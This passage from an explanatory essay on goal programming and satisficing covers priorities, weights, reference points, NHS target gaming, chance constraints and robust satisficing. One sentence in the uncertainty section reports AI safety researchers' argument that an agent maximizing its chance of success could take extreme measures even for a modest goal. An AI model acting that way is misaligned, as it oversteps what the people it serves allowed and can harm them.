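| Profit, then contract, then hours | 30 | 26.7 | 2,000 | 86.7 | 6.7 hours over |
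| Hours, then contract, then profit | 30 | 20 | 1,800 | 80 | Profit 200 short |
| Profit, then hours, then contract | 20 | 40 | 2,000 | 80 | 10 units short |
| Equal percentage weights | 30 | 26.7 | 2,000 | 86.7 | 6.7 hours over |
| Double weight on hours | 30 | 20 | 1,800 | 80 | Profit 200 short |
| Smallest worst miss | 28.8 | 25.6 | 1,920 | 83.2 | 4 percent on each goal |

**Lexicographic priorities.** A planner who ranks the goals solves a series of linear programs. If profit ranks first, the first program minimizes the profit shortfall, which is zero for every plan that earns at least 2,000. The second minimizes the contract shortfall among those plans, which leaves only plans with at least 30 units of A. The third minimizes the hours above 80 among the plans that remain. Replacing 1⅓ units of B with another unit of A would keep profit the same but add two-thirds of an hour, so the best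 plan is A = 30 and B = 26.7.

Any two of the three goals can be met together, so only the lowest-ranked goal is missed. The order of the other two makes no difference, so the six possible rankings produce only three plans.

Charnes and Cooper express such a ranking with "preemptive" weights. The weight on a higher priority is so large that no multiple of a lower one can match it. If profit ranks first, a shortfall of 1 in profit matters more than any number of extra labor hours. They also allow several goals to share a priority level, with ordinary weights among them. Harrald, Leotta and colleagues (1978), who studied the same Coast Guard program, pointed out in *A note on the limitations of goal programming* that such a ranking is incompatible with preferences based on a utility function. González-Pachón and Romero agree, but they blame careless use of the ranking rather than the ranking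 itself. That seems right, since a legal limit on working hours might deserve absolute priority, but a round number for profit rarely does.

Lower-ranked goals can also have no influence on the result. If the planner ranks profit first and sets its target at 2,600, only one plan reaches it, so the goals for hours and the contract can't affect the choice. González-Pachón and Romero describe a check of more than twenty published applications, all but one of which had at least one idle priority level like this. More than a quarter of all the goals were idle. Long lists of priorities and very ambitious targets both make this more likely.

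**Weights.** A planner willing to trade one goal against another can add up the misses, but the sum depends on the units. With equal weights on the raw figures, the factory chooses the plan that runs 6.7 hours over. If it records profit in thousands, a shortfall of 200 becomes 0.2, and the same weights lead it to choose the plan that earns only 1,800. González-Pachón and Romero suggest dividing each deviation by its target to turn it into a percentage, though this doesn't work for a target of zero.

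On the percentage scale, the plan that runs 6.7 hours over misses by 8.3 percent, the plan that earns 1,800 (a shortfall of 200) misses by 10 percent, and the plan that breaks the contract misses by 33.3 percent. With equal weights, the solver picks the plan that runs over on hours. Doubling the weight on hours raises that plan's weighted miss to 16.7 percent, so the solver picks the plan that earns 1,800 instead.

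The change from one plan to the other is abrupt. Starting from A = 30 and B = 20, each extra unit of B adds 1.25 percent to the overrun and takes 1.5 percent off the profit shortfall. If the weight on hours is less than 1.2 times the weight on profit, the solver adds B until profit reaches its target, and if it is more, the solver adds none. Harrald and colleagues also observed that standard linear goal programs tend to have their optimal solutions at extreme points. A goal program is therefore as likely as profit maximization to end up at a corner, but the targets create new corners inside the feasible region.

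The minimax form, also called Chebyshev goal programming, minimizes the largest miss instead of the sum. The planner adds a variable D, requires every percentage miss to be at most D, and minimizes D. In the factory, D comes to 4 percent, and the plan misses each goal by exactly that much. The misses add up to 12 percent, more than the 8.3 percent for the plan with equal weights. Charnes and Cooper thought this form had a natural appeal where fairness matters, and mentioned a model for dividing state funds among educational institutions.

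González-Pachón and Romero regard these two forms as opposite poles. Adding up the misses can leave one goal far behind, and minimizing the worst miss can produce a poor total. A combined version minimizes

(1 − λ) × worst miss + λ × sum of misses,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the factory makes 30 units of A and about 23.6 of B. It fulfills the contract and misses the other two goals by about 4.5 percent each. Neither of the pure forms would have produced that compromise.

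### What keeps the plan away from the extreme

A planner who maximizes profit and treats the contract as binding makes 30 units of A and 40 of B. That plan earns 2,400 but takes 100 hours and causes 800 of damage that the profit figure omits, so it is worth 1,600. The goal programs that meet the contract produce better plans. One runs 6.7 hours over and is worth about 1,733, and the other stops at 80 hours and is worth 1,800.

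This improvement occurs because the penalty on profit reaches zero at 2,000 and stays there, so the other 400 does not reduce it further. The hours goal also penalizes the additional hours.

A goal program rewards exceeding a target only if the surplus has a negative weight. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, point out that goal programmers assume, usually without saying so, that no deviation has a negative weight. Planners who set attainable targets therefore receive "exactly what we ask for", even if something better was available. Ogryczak and Lahoda consider this a defect, because the result can be a dominated plan, and they correct it by giving surpluses a negative weight. For a planner who distrusts the metric, this correction would remove the protection against maximizing it. If profit is the only goal and each unit above 2,000 earns even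 a tiny reward, the solver chooses 2,600.

Without a reward, the solver is only indifferent to the extreme. Suppose the planner never thought of an hours goal and wrote down only the profit target and the contract. Every plan that meets both then has a penalty of zero. These plans form a triangle, and a solver that returns a corner will choose one of the following:

| Plan | Profit | Labor hours | True worth |
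|---|---|---|---|
| A = 30, B = 26.7 | 2,000 | 86.7 | 1,733 |
| A = 30, B = 40 | 2,400 | 100 | 1,600 |
| A = 50, B = 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,200 |

The profit maximizer's plan is still among them, and one of the others is worse. Making the profit goal two-sided removes the maximizer's plan, because earning 2,400 now misses the target by 400. It doesn't remove A = 50 and B = 0, which earns exactly 2,000 and does just as much damage. A two-sided goal prevents extremes in the quantity it targets, but it prevents extremes in an omitted quantity only if the two happen to rise together.

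The protection also depends on the target being within reach. Below the target, each additional unit reduces the penalty at the full rate, so minimizing the shortfall is the same as maximizing. A factory whose only goal is a profit of 3,000 ends up at 2,600, with all the damage. Charnes and Cooper use this equivalence to solve an example from a staffing model for the U.S. Navy. For one period, the targets are 70 workers of one type and 300 of another. Each worker of the first type uses 15 units of a limited resource and each worker of the second uses 13, so meeting both targets would take 4,950 units, but only 4,000 are available. Exceeding a target never improves a plan, so they drop the absolute values and maximize the number of workers. As is typical of maximization, the solution goes as far as the limits allow, with the first type at its required minimum of 44 and the rest of the resource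 going to about 257 workers of the second type.

Even with attainable targets, the solver minimizes the total shortfall as thoroughly as it would maximize profit, so its plans have no margin. In the factory, every lexicographic plan meets its two higher-ranked goals exactly, and a small error in the profit figure or the time sheets is enough to make it miss one. Charnes and Cooper addressed uncertain figures separately, with chance constraints, which require a plan to meet a condition with a stated probability.

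The other consequence is that the measures behind the targets are proxies too. Suppose the planner can move some work to a night crew whose hours don't appear on the time sheets. Shifting 6.7 hours to that crew allows A = 30 and B = 26.7 to meet all three targets on paper. The plan is still worth 1,733, because it still takes 86.7 total hours of labor. A profit maximizer would have no reason to move the work, but the goal program creates one by penalizing recorded hours.

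### How far goal programming follows Simon

Operations researchers often treat goal programming as a mathematical form of satisficing. Ogryczak and Lahoda call goal programming the usual way of putting Simon's idea into practice. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, writes in a biography of Cooper that he and his coauthors introduced the method in 1955 "in accordance with Herbert Simon's notion" of satisficing.

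The historical part of this claim is doubtful. Charnes and Cooper dated the invention to about 1952, a year before Simon's draft, and the word "satisficing" first appeared the year after the pay study. Cooper and Simon were colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, so they may well have influenced each other. But in 1974 Charnes and colleagues described the pay study as an attempt to show what else linear programming could do. The 1975 survey doesn't mention Simon in its text or its reference list. The INFORMS account also credits the 1955 work with "prioritized goals", although that work was a regression problem with side conditions. The connection to Simon looks like a later interpretation of a method that began as curve fitting.

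The later interpretation of goal programming as satisficing can still be correct. Both methods replace "as much as possible" with a level for each thing that matters. When some plan reaches every level, they also accept the same plans, because a total shortfall of zero means that the plan meets every aspiration level, which is all Simon required. In fact, a standard way to find a feasible plan for a linear program is to minimize the total amount by which a plan violates the constraints.

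When no plan reaches every level, only a goal program returns the plan that comes closest. To find that plan, the planner must start with a complete description of the feasible plans and a way to compare misses on different goals. Simon's rule requires neither, so the house seller can accept the first offer of $15,000 without knowing what later buyers would have offered.

González-Pachón and Romero make the strongest case for the link between goal programming and satisficing, but their version of Simon is already close to goal programming. In their summary, his decision-maker tries to get as close as possible to a set of targets, which is a minimization problem. Simon's decision-maker instead accepts an option that reaches the targets and stops there. In an earlier note, *Satisficing logic and goal programming* (2004), they set out axioms that underlie goal programming and interpreted them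 in terms of satisficing. They claimed only to have established "some links", which is probably right. Such an interpretation can show that the method is compatible with Simon's ideas, but not that a satisficer would choose the plan that a goal program returns.

González-Pachón and Romero also acknowledge that a weighted goal program is equivalent to maximizing a utility function that adds up a separate score for each goal. For the factory's profit goal, that score rises steadily until profit reaches 2,000, then stays flat. The same plan can therefore be described as either satisficing or maximizing, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one description.

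*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) combines the two descriptions. In its model of an idealized organization, a boss sets aspiration levels and a staff prepares plans. If the staff can't reach the levels, it comes as close as it can. If it can exceed them, it uses the surplus according to its own preferences. The boss then accepts a plan or changes the levels. Wierzbicki admits that people usually satisfice because they have no time to optimize, which makes his perfectly efficient staff a strange assumption. He replies that one can define efficiency relative to the time available, and that the staff doesn't have to optimize for the organization as a whole.

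Goal programming divides the work in a similar way, with the planner as the boss and the solver as the staff. The planner can satisfice by setting levels, looking at the result and adjusting them, but the solver never satisfices. Wierzbicki's staff goes on to use up any surplus, while an ordinary goal program gives the solver no reason to do so, which makes it closer to Simon's satisficing in that respect than Wierzbicki's model is.

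## Choosing target levels and weights, and how the choices go wrong

A planner who uses goal programming has to set a target for every goal and choose how to compare misses when no plan meets every target. The solver takes these choices as given. If the profit target is too low, the factory may forgo profit it could have earned without hurting its other goals. If the target is too high, the solver ends up maximizing profit, which the planner wanted to avoid.

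### Targets that are too low

Suppose the planner asks for a profit of at least 1,500, no more than 80 labor hours and at least 20 units of A, and that units of A beyond 20 have no value apart from the profit they bring. Making 25 units of A and 20 of B earns 1,600, while making 20 of A and 30 of B earns 1,700, and each plan takes 70 hours. Both plans meet every target, so both have a penalty of zero and the solver may return either. The plan that earns 1,600 is dominated, meaning that another available plan is better on at least one criterion and at least as good on the rest.

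The loss can be larger if the solver returns a corner of the acceptable region, such as 40 units of A and none of B, which earns 1,600 in 80 hours. In the same time, the factory could earn 2,000 by making 20 units of A and 40 of B. The hidden damage starts only above 80 hours, so the first plan gives up 400 without avoiding any damage.

One easy target is enough to cause this, even if another is out of reach. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two costs, where the first cannot go below 1. The planner sets targets of 0 for the first and 3 for the second. A plan with costs of 1 and 3 misses the first target by 1 and meets the second. A plan with costs of 1 and 2 is clearly better, but it has the same penalty because beating the second target doesn't reduce the penalty.

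### Targets that are too high

A factory whose only goal is an unreachable profit target maximizes profit. With several goals, a target that is out of reach makes the result depend on the weights. If the targets remain 80 hours and 20 units of A, and the profit target is 2,000, only one plan, A = 20 and B = 40, meets all three, so the solver chooses it whatever the weights are. Suppose the profit target is raised to 2,600 and each miss is measured as a percentage of its target. Beyond 80 hours, each extra unit of B takes about 1.15 percent off the profit shortfall and adds 1.25 percent to the hours overrun. With equal weights, the solver stays at 80 hours. If the planner gives profit just 10 percent more weight than hours, the solver moves to A = 20 and B = 60, which is the profit maximizer's plan and causes 800 of damage.

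A planner can check for both errors by solving one extra linear program per goal, maximizing that goal's metric with the other targets as hard constraints. In this example, the maximum profit is 2,000. A lower profit target could allow a dominated plan, while a higher one can't be met without missing another target.

### Units, weights and priorities

Dividing each miss by its target puts money and hours on one scale, but it also makes a goal's importance depend on its target level. Suppose the contract is for 30 units of A, the hours target is 80 and all percentage misses have equal weight. With a profit target of 2,000, the solver chooses a plan that runs 6.7 hours over and earns 2,000. If the planner raises the profit target to 2,600, the solver chooses a plan that uses 80 hours and earns only 1,800. Raising the target lowers the profit because dividing by a larger number makes each unit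 of profit count for less. The planner can avoid this by dividing by a quantity that doesn't change with the target, such as the gap between the best and worst attainable values. That also works when a target is zero.

González-Pachón and Romero suggest three ways to settle the weights. In the analytic hierarchy process, managers compare the goals two at a time, and an analyst calculates weights from their answers. In an interactive method, the analyst derives the weights from a dialogue with the decision-maker, as researchers have done to plan feed for dairy cows in Andalusia. The third way is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the weights and checks whether the plan changes too. This check seems essential whichever method the planner uses. In the factory with a profit target of 2,600, the planner would find that a 10 percent change in one weight adds 20 hours of labor.

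Ranking the goals avoids the choice of weights, but it can leave the lower-ranked goals with no effect on which plan is chosen. González-Pachón and Romero add that two-sided goals make this more likely, because few plans hit a value exactly. A planner can detect the problem by checking, after each level, whether more than one plan remains.

Rankings can also be unstable. Ogryczak and Lahoda warn that an arbitrarily small change in a coefficient can produce a very different plan. Suppose both of the factory's products earned 30 per unit, and the planner ranked a profit target of 3,000 first and the 80-hour target second. The factory could earn at most 2,400, and several plans would earn that much. Among these, the planner would choose A = 0 and B = 80 to meet the hours target. If a unit of A earned 30.01 instead, the plan with A = 20 and B = 60 would earn 0.20 more, so the planner would have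 to choose it and the factory would work 100 hours.

### Finding and repairing dominated plans

Operations researchers argued about the method's faults in the 1980s. Zeleny published *The pros and cons of goal programming* in 1981. *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985) called the method a topic of "much controversy" and tried to identify when its use is easiest to defend. González-Pachón and Romero think critics who faulted the method for producing dominated plans made "a mountain out of a molehill", since small additions to the program prevent such plans.

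A simple test for a dominated plan is to require every criterion to stay at least as good as it is now and then maximize the total improvement. If the maximum is zero, no other plan dominates the current one. For A = 25 and B = 20, the test keeps profit at 1,600 or more, hours at 70 or fewer and A at 20 or more. It finds the plan with A = 20 and B = 30, which earns 100 more in the same time. Edward Hannan published a test for goal programs in 1980, and *A new approach for generating efficient solutions within the goal programming model* (2011) presents another that also supplies a better plan when the original plan fails. *Goal programming and pareto efficiency* (Tamiz and Jones, 1996) builds detection into the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving linear programs, and offers two ways to restore efficiency.

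Abu Masud and Ching-Lai Hwang proposed a simpler repair in 1981: a new lowest priority level that maximizes the total amount by which the plan beats its targets. In the factory with targets of 1,500 in profit, 80 hours and 20 units, this level adds up the profit above 1,500 and the hours saved below 80, both as percentages. It selects A = 20 and B = 40, which earns 2,000 in 80 hours. The repair does no harm because the higher-ranked hours goal keeps the plan out of the damaging range.

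### Wierzbicki's reference points

Wierzbicki built the improvement into the method from the start. The planner's targets form a reference point, and the solver maximizes an achievement function that measures how a plan compares with it. Let dᵢ be the amount by which a plan beats target i, with a negative value if it falls short. One of Wierzbicki's simplest functions is:

score = the smaller of (ρ × the smallest dᵢ) and (the sum of all dᵢ)

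The analyst chooses the number ρ, which must be at least as large as the number of goals. If the plan misses any target, the first term is never the larger one, so the solver tries to reduce the worst miss. Once the plan meets every target, the solver tries to increase the total surplus, but it can't neglect any one goal, because a very small surplus on that goal would keep the first term low. A higher ρ gives the solver more freedom to increase the surplus wherever that is easiest.

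We can apply this to the factory by treating the contract for 20 units as a firm limit and setting targets of 1,500 for profit and 80 for hours. With two goals, ρ can be 2. The table shows the surpluses as percentages of the targets.

| Plan | Profit surplus | Hours surplus | 2 × smallest | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 25, B = 20 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 13.3 |
| A = 20, B = 30 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
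| A = 20, B = 40 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| A = 20, B = 60 | 73.3 | −25.0 | −50.0 | 48.3 | −50.0 |

The best plan is A = 20 and B = 29.7, which beats both targets by 12.8 percent and scores 25.6. An ordinary goal program would accept any of the first three plans. Wierzbicki's function ranks them, and it rejects the profit maximizer's plan for missing the hours target. With ρ = 10, the solver chooses A = 20 and B = 37.5, which earns about 1,925 in 77.5 hours, so more of the surplus is in profit.

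The calculation is still a linear program. The solver maximizes a new variable y, which cannot exceed the sum of the surpluses or ρ times any one of them, while staying within the factory's limits. The planner can also use the sign of the best score to judge whether the targets were realistic. If the score is positive, some plan beats every target. If it is zero, some plan meets every target but none beats them all. If it is negative, no plan meets them all.

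Wierzbicki intended planners to use the function repeatedly. The planner first sees the highest and lowest attainable values of each metric, then names a set of targets. The computer returns the best plan for those targets, along with alternatives it finds by making one target at a time more demanding. The alternatives are widely spread if the targets are far from anything attainable, and show the nearby trade-offs in detail if the targets are close. The planner accepts a plan or tries new targets. Wierzbicki proved that the planner can reach any nondominated plan by setting the targets to that plan's values, whatever value of ρ the analyst chooses. That makes the choice of ρ much less important than the choice of weights in a goal program, provided the planner revises the targets.

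The simple function can still produce ties. In Ogryczak and Lahoda's example with two costs, both plans miss the first target by 1, so both score −ρ. They break the tie with a second priority level that minimizes the weighted sum of the gaps between costs and targets. They prove that the chosen plan is never dominated. If another plan were at least as good on every criterion and better on one, its worst gap would be no larger and its weighted sum would be smaller, so the solver would have chosen it.

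### When the slack is worth keeping

All these repairs assume that the planner has listed everything that matters, which makes them a mixed blessing for someone who distrusts the metric.

Suppose the planner never thought of an hours goal and asks only for a profit of 1,500 and 20 units of A. In an ordinary goal program, A = 20 and B = 30 would be an acceptable plan, earning 1,700 in 70 hours. Adding Masud and Hwang's extra level, counting only surplus profit, would change the solution to A = 20 and B = 60, the plan with the highest profit. Using Wierzbicki's function with profit as the only criterion would give the same plan, however low the profit target.

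At the factory's damage of 40 per hour above 80, the repair is still worthwhile, because the maximizer's plan has a true worth of 1,800, 100 more than the plan with slack. If the damage is more than 45 per hour, the plan with slack is better, and at 100 per hour it is worth 1,700 while the maximizer's plan is worth 600. The slack therefore acts as insurance. It gives up 100 if the damage is 40 per hour and 900 if there is none, but the plan is still worth 1,700 however harmful the extra hours are.

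The profit target alone doesn't provide this insurance, because the plan A = 50, B = 0 also meets both targets and takes 100 hours. The planner needs some other reason to choose the 70-hour plan, such as knowing that the factory ran that way last year without trouble.

The operations researchers González-Pachón and Romero also see a case for slack. They note that nondominated plans in engineering design can be very unstable, and that it can then make sense to disregard efficiency and look for a stable plan.

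A planner could also reward surpluses only on metrics they trust. With all three original targets, a final priority level that only reduces hours would select A = 20 and B = 23.3. That plan earns exactly 1,500 in 63.3 hours, and no other plan dominates it. The drawback is that this level rewards every cut in recorded hours, even one made by moving work to the unrecorded night crew. It would therefore reward moving all the work there, whereas an ordinary goal program stops rewarding such moves once the recorded total is down to 80 hours.

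### Whether targets stop gaming

The National Health Service (NHS) in England offers evidence of how people respond to targets. From 2001 to 2005, its organizations received annual ratings of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this system "targets and terror". Newspapers publicized the failures, and six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals got zero stars in the first year lost their jobs.

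Ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75 percent of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only three services met it in the year before the ratings covered them, but 26 of 31 did by 2004–05. Wales, which had the same target without the ratings, never met it and lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60. England had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and the proportion reached in that time hardly improved.

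Some of the English improvement was false. The number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but health inspectors found that in some services it spiked at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. Staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" the times. The inspectors estimated that the corrections improved a service's figure by at most 6 percent, while performance had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the gain was real.

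Other loopholes are harder to measure. The share of emergency calls that ambulance services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and services started timing their responses at different moments. In Wiltshire, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

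The bunching at eight minutes comes from the target's sharp cutoff. A response in 7 minutes 59 seconds counted as a success and one in 8 minutes 1 second as a failure, so changing a record by two seconds could change the result. Under a penalty that grew with each second of delay, as in a goal program, the same change would gain almost nothing, though staff would still have a reason to take a little time off every record. A gradual penalty would also fit the medical evidence better. Among Scottish cardiac arrest patients whom ambulance crews reached within 14 minutes, 6 percent survived to leave the hospital. Researchers estimated that 8 to 10 percent would have survived if crews had reached them in eight or five minutes.

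Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Officially, the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. But in 2004–05, when the official share seen within four hours was 96 percent, only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Some hospitals brought in extra staff for the measurement period, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them in time. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

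Targets can also hold back good performance. If officials base next year's target on this year's result, managers have a reason not to do too well. Bevan and Hood quote an economist's remark that a wise Soviet factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. Simon's moving aspiration level creates the same problem when one person sets the level and another does the work.

Even so, the case for the English targets is strong. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan argued that they brought real improvements in care, while his opponent, James Gubb, argued that they had drawn attention away from underlying problems. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10, 16 and 22 percent of those on waiting lists in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland respectively,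 which had no star ratings. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the approach had worked on waiting times. Bevan and Hamblin add that managers would probably not take a system seriously if it gave them no incentive to game it.

Gaming also occurs without targets. New York State published death rates after heart surgery without setting a target, and one study found that such reporting gives hospitals an incentive to turn away the most difficult patients. A target does limit how much cheating is worthwhile. If the target is to reach 75 percent of urgent calls in time, an ambulance service that already reaches 80 percent gains little by falsifying more records. The target limits honest effort for the same reason, and Bevan and Hood observed that ambulance services aimed to meet the 75 percent target but not to exceed it.

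Nobody audited the English figures systematically, so the full extent of gaming is unknown. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations engaged in gaming. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of the data, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when. Bevan and Hamblin would also measure outcomes, such as how often crews restart a patient's heart, because falsifying response times would not improve them. When Bevan and Hood were writing, however, the NHS was moving toward self-assessment and fewer site visits.

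## Targets under uncertainty and the limits of a capped utility

The planner in the earlier examples knew what every plan would earn. In practice, prices and costs vary, and often no plan is certain to reach the target. Simon's rule accepts an option only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, so in that case it would reject every plan. The planner can instead accept a plan with at least a stated probability of success, such as 95 percent, or choose the plan most likely to succeed. Choosing the plan most likely to succeed is a form of maximization, and AI safety researchers have argued that it could lead an agent with a modest goal to take extreme measures.

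### Chance constraints and the P-model

Charnes, Cooper and Gifford Symonds devised chance constraints while scheduling heating oil production and storage for Standard Oil of New Jersey. A plan must meet each such constraint with at least a stated probability. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, which Charnes and Cooper published in 1963, combines these constraints with three possible objectives. The E-model maximizes the expected value of a quantity such as profit, the V-model minimizes its variance, and the P-model maximizes the probability of reaching a given level. Charnes and Cooper proved that, under certain conditions, a planner can rewrite each model as an optimization problem with no random quantities.

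Suppose the factory's first product still earns 40 per unit, but the second product's earnings per unit are now normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The limits of 100 labor hours and 80 machine slots still apply, and the planner regards a profit of 1,900 as satisfactory. The second product earns at least 13.55 per unit with 95 percent probability, so requiring a 95 percent chance of reaching 1,900 is the same as imposing the linear constraint 40A + 13.55B ≥ 1,900.

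| Rule | A | B | Expected profit | Chance of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected profit | 20 | 60 | 2,600 | 88% |
| The same, with at least a 95% chance of 1,900 | 42.2 | 15.5 | 2,155 | 95% |
| Maximize the chance of 1,900 | 47.5 to 50 | 0 | 1,900 to 2,000 | 100% |

Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explained why someone might want to use the P-model. The E-model can choose a plan with a very high expected value but very little chance of attaining it, while many people and firms prefer a smaller gain that they are likely to get. They also noted that the P-model usually has many solutions, because the planner gains nothing by exceeding the target level. In the factory example, the P-model rates making 47.5 units of the first product as highly as making 50, although making 50 earns 100 more.

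The P-model is cautious only while some plan is certain to reach the level. If the planner raises the level to 2,100, no plan is certain to reach it. Making 50 units of the first product earns 2,000 for sure, which now counts as a complete failure. The P-model switches to A = 20 and B = 60, the plan that maximizes expected profit, because it has an 80 percent chance of reaching 2,100. None of these rules does anything about the damage that the profit figure omits, since every plan they choose takes at least 95 labor hours.

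Whether the P-model is still satisficing is debatable. Charnes and Cooper claimed only that it lets researchers study Simon's suggestions alongside the usual optimizing objectives. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, explain that when outcomes are uncertain, a decider can only estimate each option's probability of meeting the target, and "according to the optimizing principle" should choose the option with the highest probability. That principle is an addition to Simon's rule. A decider could instead take the first option with a 95 percent chance of success, which would be closer to what Simon described.

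### A random target is a utility function

A decision-maker who maximizes the chance of meeting a target also maximizes expected utility, provided the target is independent of the options. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) gave a short proof in *Expected Utility without Utility*.

Let X be the uncertain payoff from an option, and let T be a target that may itself be uncertain. Independence means that learning X tells the decider nothing about T. Let U(x) be the probability that T is at most x, which statisticians call the distribution function of T. If the payoff turns out to be x, the probability that it meets the target is U(x). Averaging over all possible payoffs gives:

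P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x)

The last expression is the expected value of U(X), which is the option's expected utility for someone with utility function U. The two rules therefore rank all options in the same order.

The proof also works in reverse. If a continuous utility function has a lowest and a highest value and never falls as the payoff rises, it can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of any options. The rescaled function has all the properties of a distribution function, so it corresponds to some random target. Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. They concluded that an observer can't tell whether someone who obeys those axioms is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

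The simplest case is a target that the decider knows to be exactly 100. U is then 0 below 100 and 1 at 100 or above. A sure payoff of 90 has an expected utility of 0, while a gamble that pays 100 with 10 percent probability and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.1. The decider therefore chooses the gamble, even though it pays only 10 on average. This choice makes sense if 100 is the price of a life-saving drug, but rarely if it is a round number in a budget.

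A little doubt about the target can reverse the choice:

| Belief about the target | Chance that a sure 90 meets it | Chance that the gamble meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Bell curve, mean 100, standard deviation 5 | 2% | 5% |
| Bell curve, mean 100, standard deviation 10 | 16% | 5% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 90% | 10% |

The decider switches to the sure 90 once the standard deviation exceeds about 6. In the last row, the utility function is a straight line, so aiming to meet the target is the same as maximizing the expected payoff. A planner who isn't sure that 100 is the right target should therefore include that uncertainty in the model rather than treat 99 as worthless.

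Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the random target, including one in which the decision-maker has a real threshold but knows it only roughly. They admit that none fully convinces them. Still, a random target accounts neatly for risk aversion. A utility function that flattens out as payoffs rise corresponds to a target that is more likely to be low than high, so the first gains matter most.

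The equivalence can fail when the target and the outcome are not independent. In Bordley and LiCalzi's example, an investor's target return depends on inflation. Suppose the investor needs 6 percent when inflation is high and 2 percent when it is low, and the two are equally likely. One portfolio returns 7 percent under high inflation and 3 percent under low inflation, while another returns 3 percent under high inflation and 7 percent under low inflation. The first always meets the target, and the second meets it half the time. Yet each has an even chance of returning 7 or 3 percent, so any utility function of the return alone gives them the same expected utility.

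### Counting the size of the miss

The fixed target is flawed because it treats a miss of 10 and a miss of 100 as equally bad. David Brown and Melvyn Sim responded in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* with a family of measures that score investments by how well they achieve a financial goal. They argue that investors usually find it easier to name a goal than to state their tolerance for risk, and they single out a class of these measures that rewards diversification.

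Maximizing the probability of reaching a target can discourage diversification. Suppose two independent investments each have a 90 percent chance of returning 110 and otherwise return nothing, and the goal is 100. An investor who puts everything into one succeeds 90 percent of the time. One who splits the money evenly needs both to pay off, which happens 81 percent of the time.

A related paper, *Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures*, describes the general procedure. A decision maker applies increasingly strict tests of risk to each option and chooses the one that passes the strictest test. For example, one test could require the average of the worst 30 percent of outcomes to reach the goal, and stricter tests could use a smaller percentage.

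Suppose the goal is again 100. One option yields 110 with 90 percent probability and 0 otherwise. Another yields 110 with 85 percent probability and 95 otherwise. The P-model ranks the first higher. But the first averages 99 over all its outcomes, so it fails every test in the series, while the second passes until the share falls below 22.5 percent. The second option therefore ranks higher on these tests, which seems right because it never falls short of the goal by more than 5.

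Even under these measures, the sure 90 can at best tie with the gamble on 100. *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty* (Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, 2016) defines such criteria to give the lowest possible score to any option that falls short of the target in every outcome. Someone who prefers the 90 has to lower the target or give up a pure satisficing criterion.

Jaillet and colleagues were mainly concerned with computation. The P-model is hard to solve in general, and even calculating a single plan's probability of success can be difficult. One of their substitutes is to find the plan that stays feasible over the largest range of conditions while meeting a cost target.

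### When the probabilities are wrong too

Every method so far needs probabilities, which a planner usually estimates from limited data. In robust optimization, the planner chooses a set of plausible distributions and finds the plan with the best worst case within it, but it is hard to judge how large the set should be. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, have the planner choose a target instead. The planner then picks the plan with the lowest fragility, their measure of how badly a plan can miss the target relative to the size of the estimation error.

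In the factory, suppose the estimated unit profits of 40 and 30 could each be too high by any amount. If one estimate is too high by 1, profit falls by the quantity made of that product, so a plan's fragility is the larger of the two quantities. With a target of 2,000, the least fragile plan makes 28.6 units of each product. It earns 2,000 if the estimates are right and loses at most 28.6 for each unit of error, while the plan that maximizes profit can lose 60 for each unit of error. Lowering the target to 1,600 allows a more robust plan, with a fragility of 22.9.

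The protection is mainly against large errors. The maximizer's plan starts 600 ahead and stays ahead unless the second estimate is too high by more than 19.

Long and colleagues tested robust satisficing on an investment portfolio and on a network that supplies goods from several locations, and found that it performed better on data the planner hadn't used. They say it reduces the "optimizer's curse", in which the option with the best estimate tends to disappoint because a high estimate is often partly an overestimate. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) extends the method to decisions that depend on predictions from data, and sets the target relative to what the planner could expect if the predictions were correct. In *From Optimization to Satisficing*, Ma, Long and Lu (2026) apply it to a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay.

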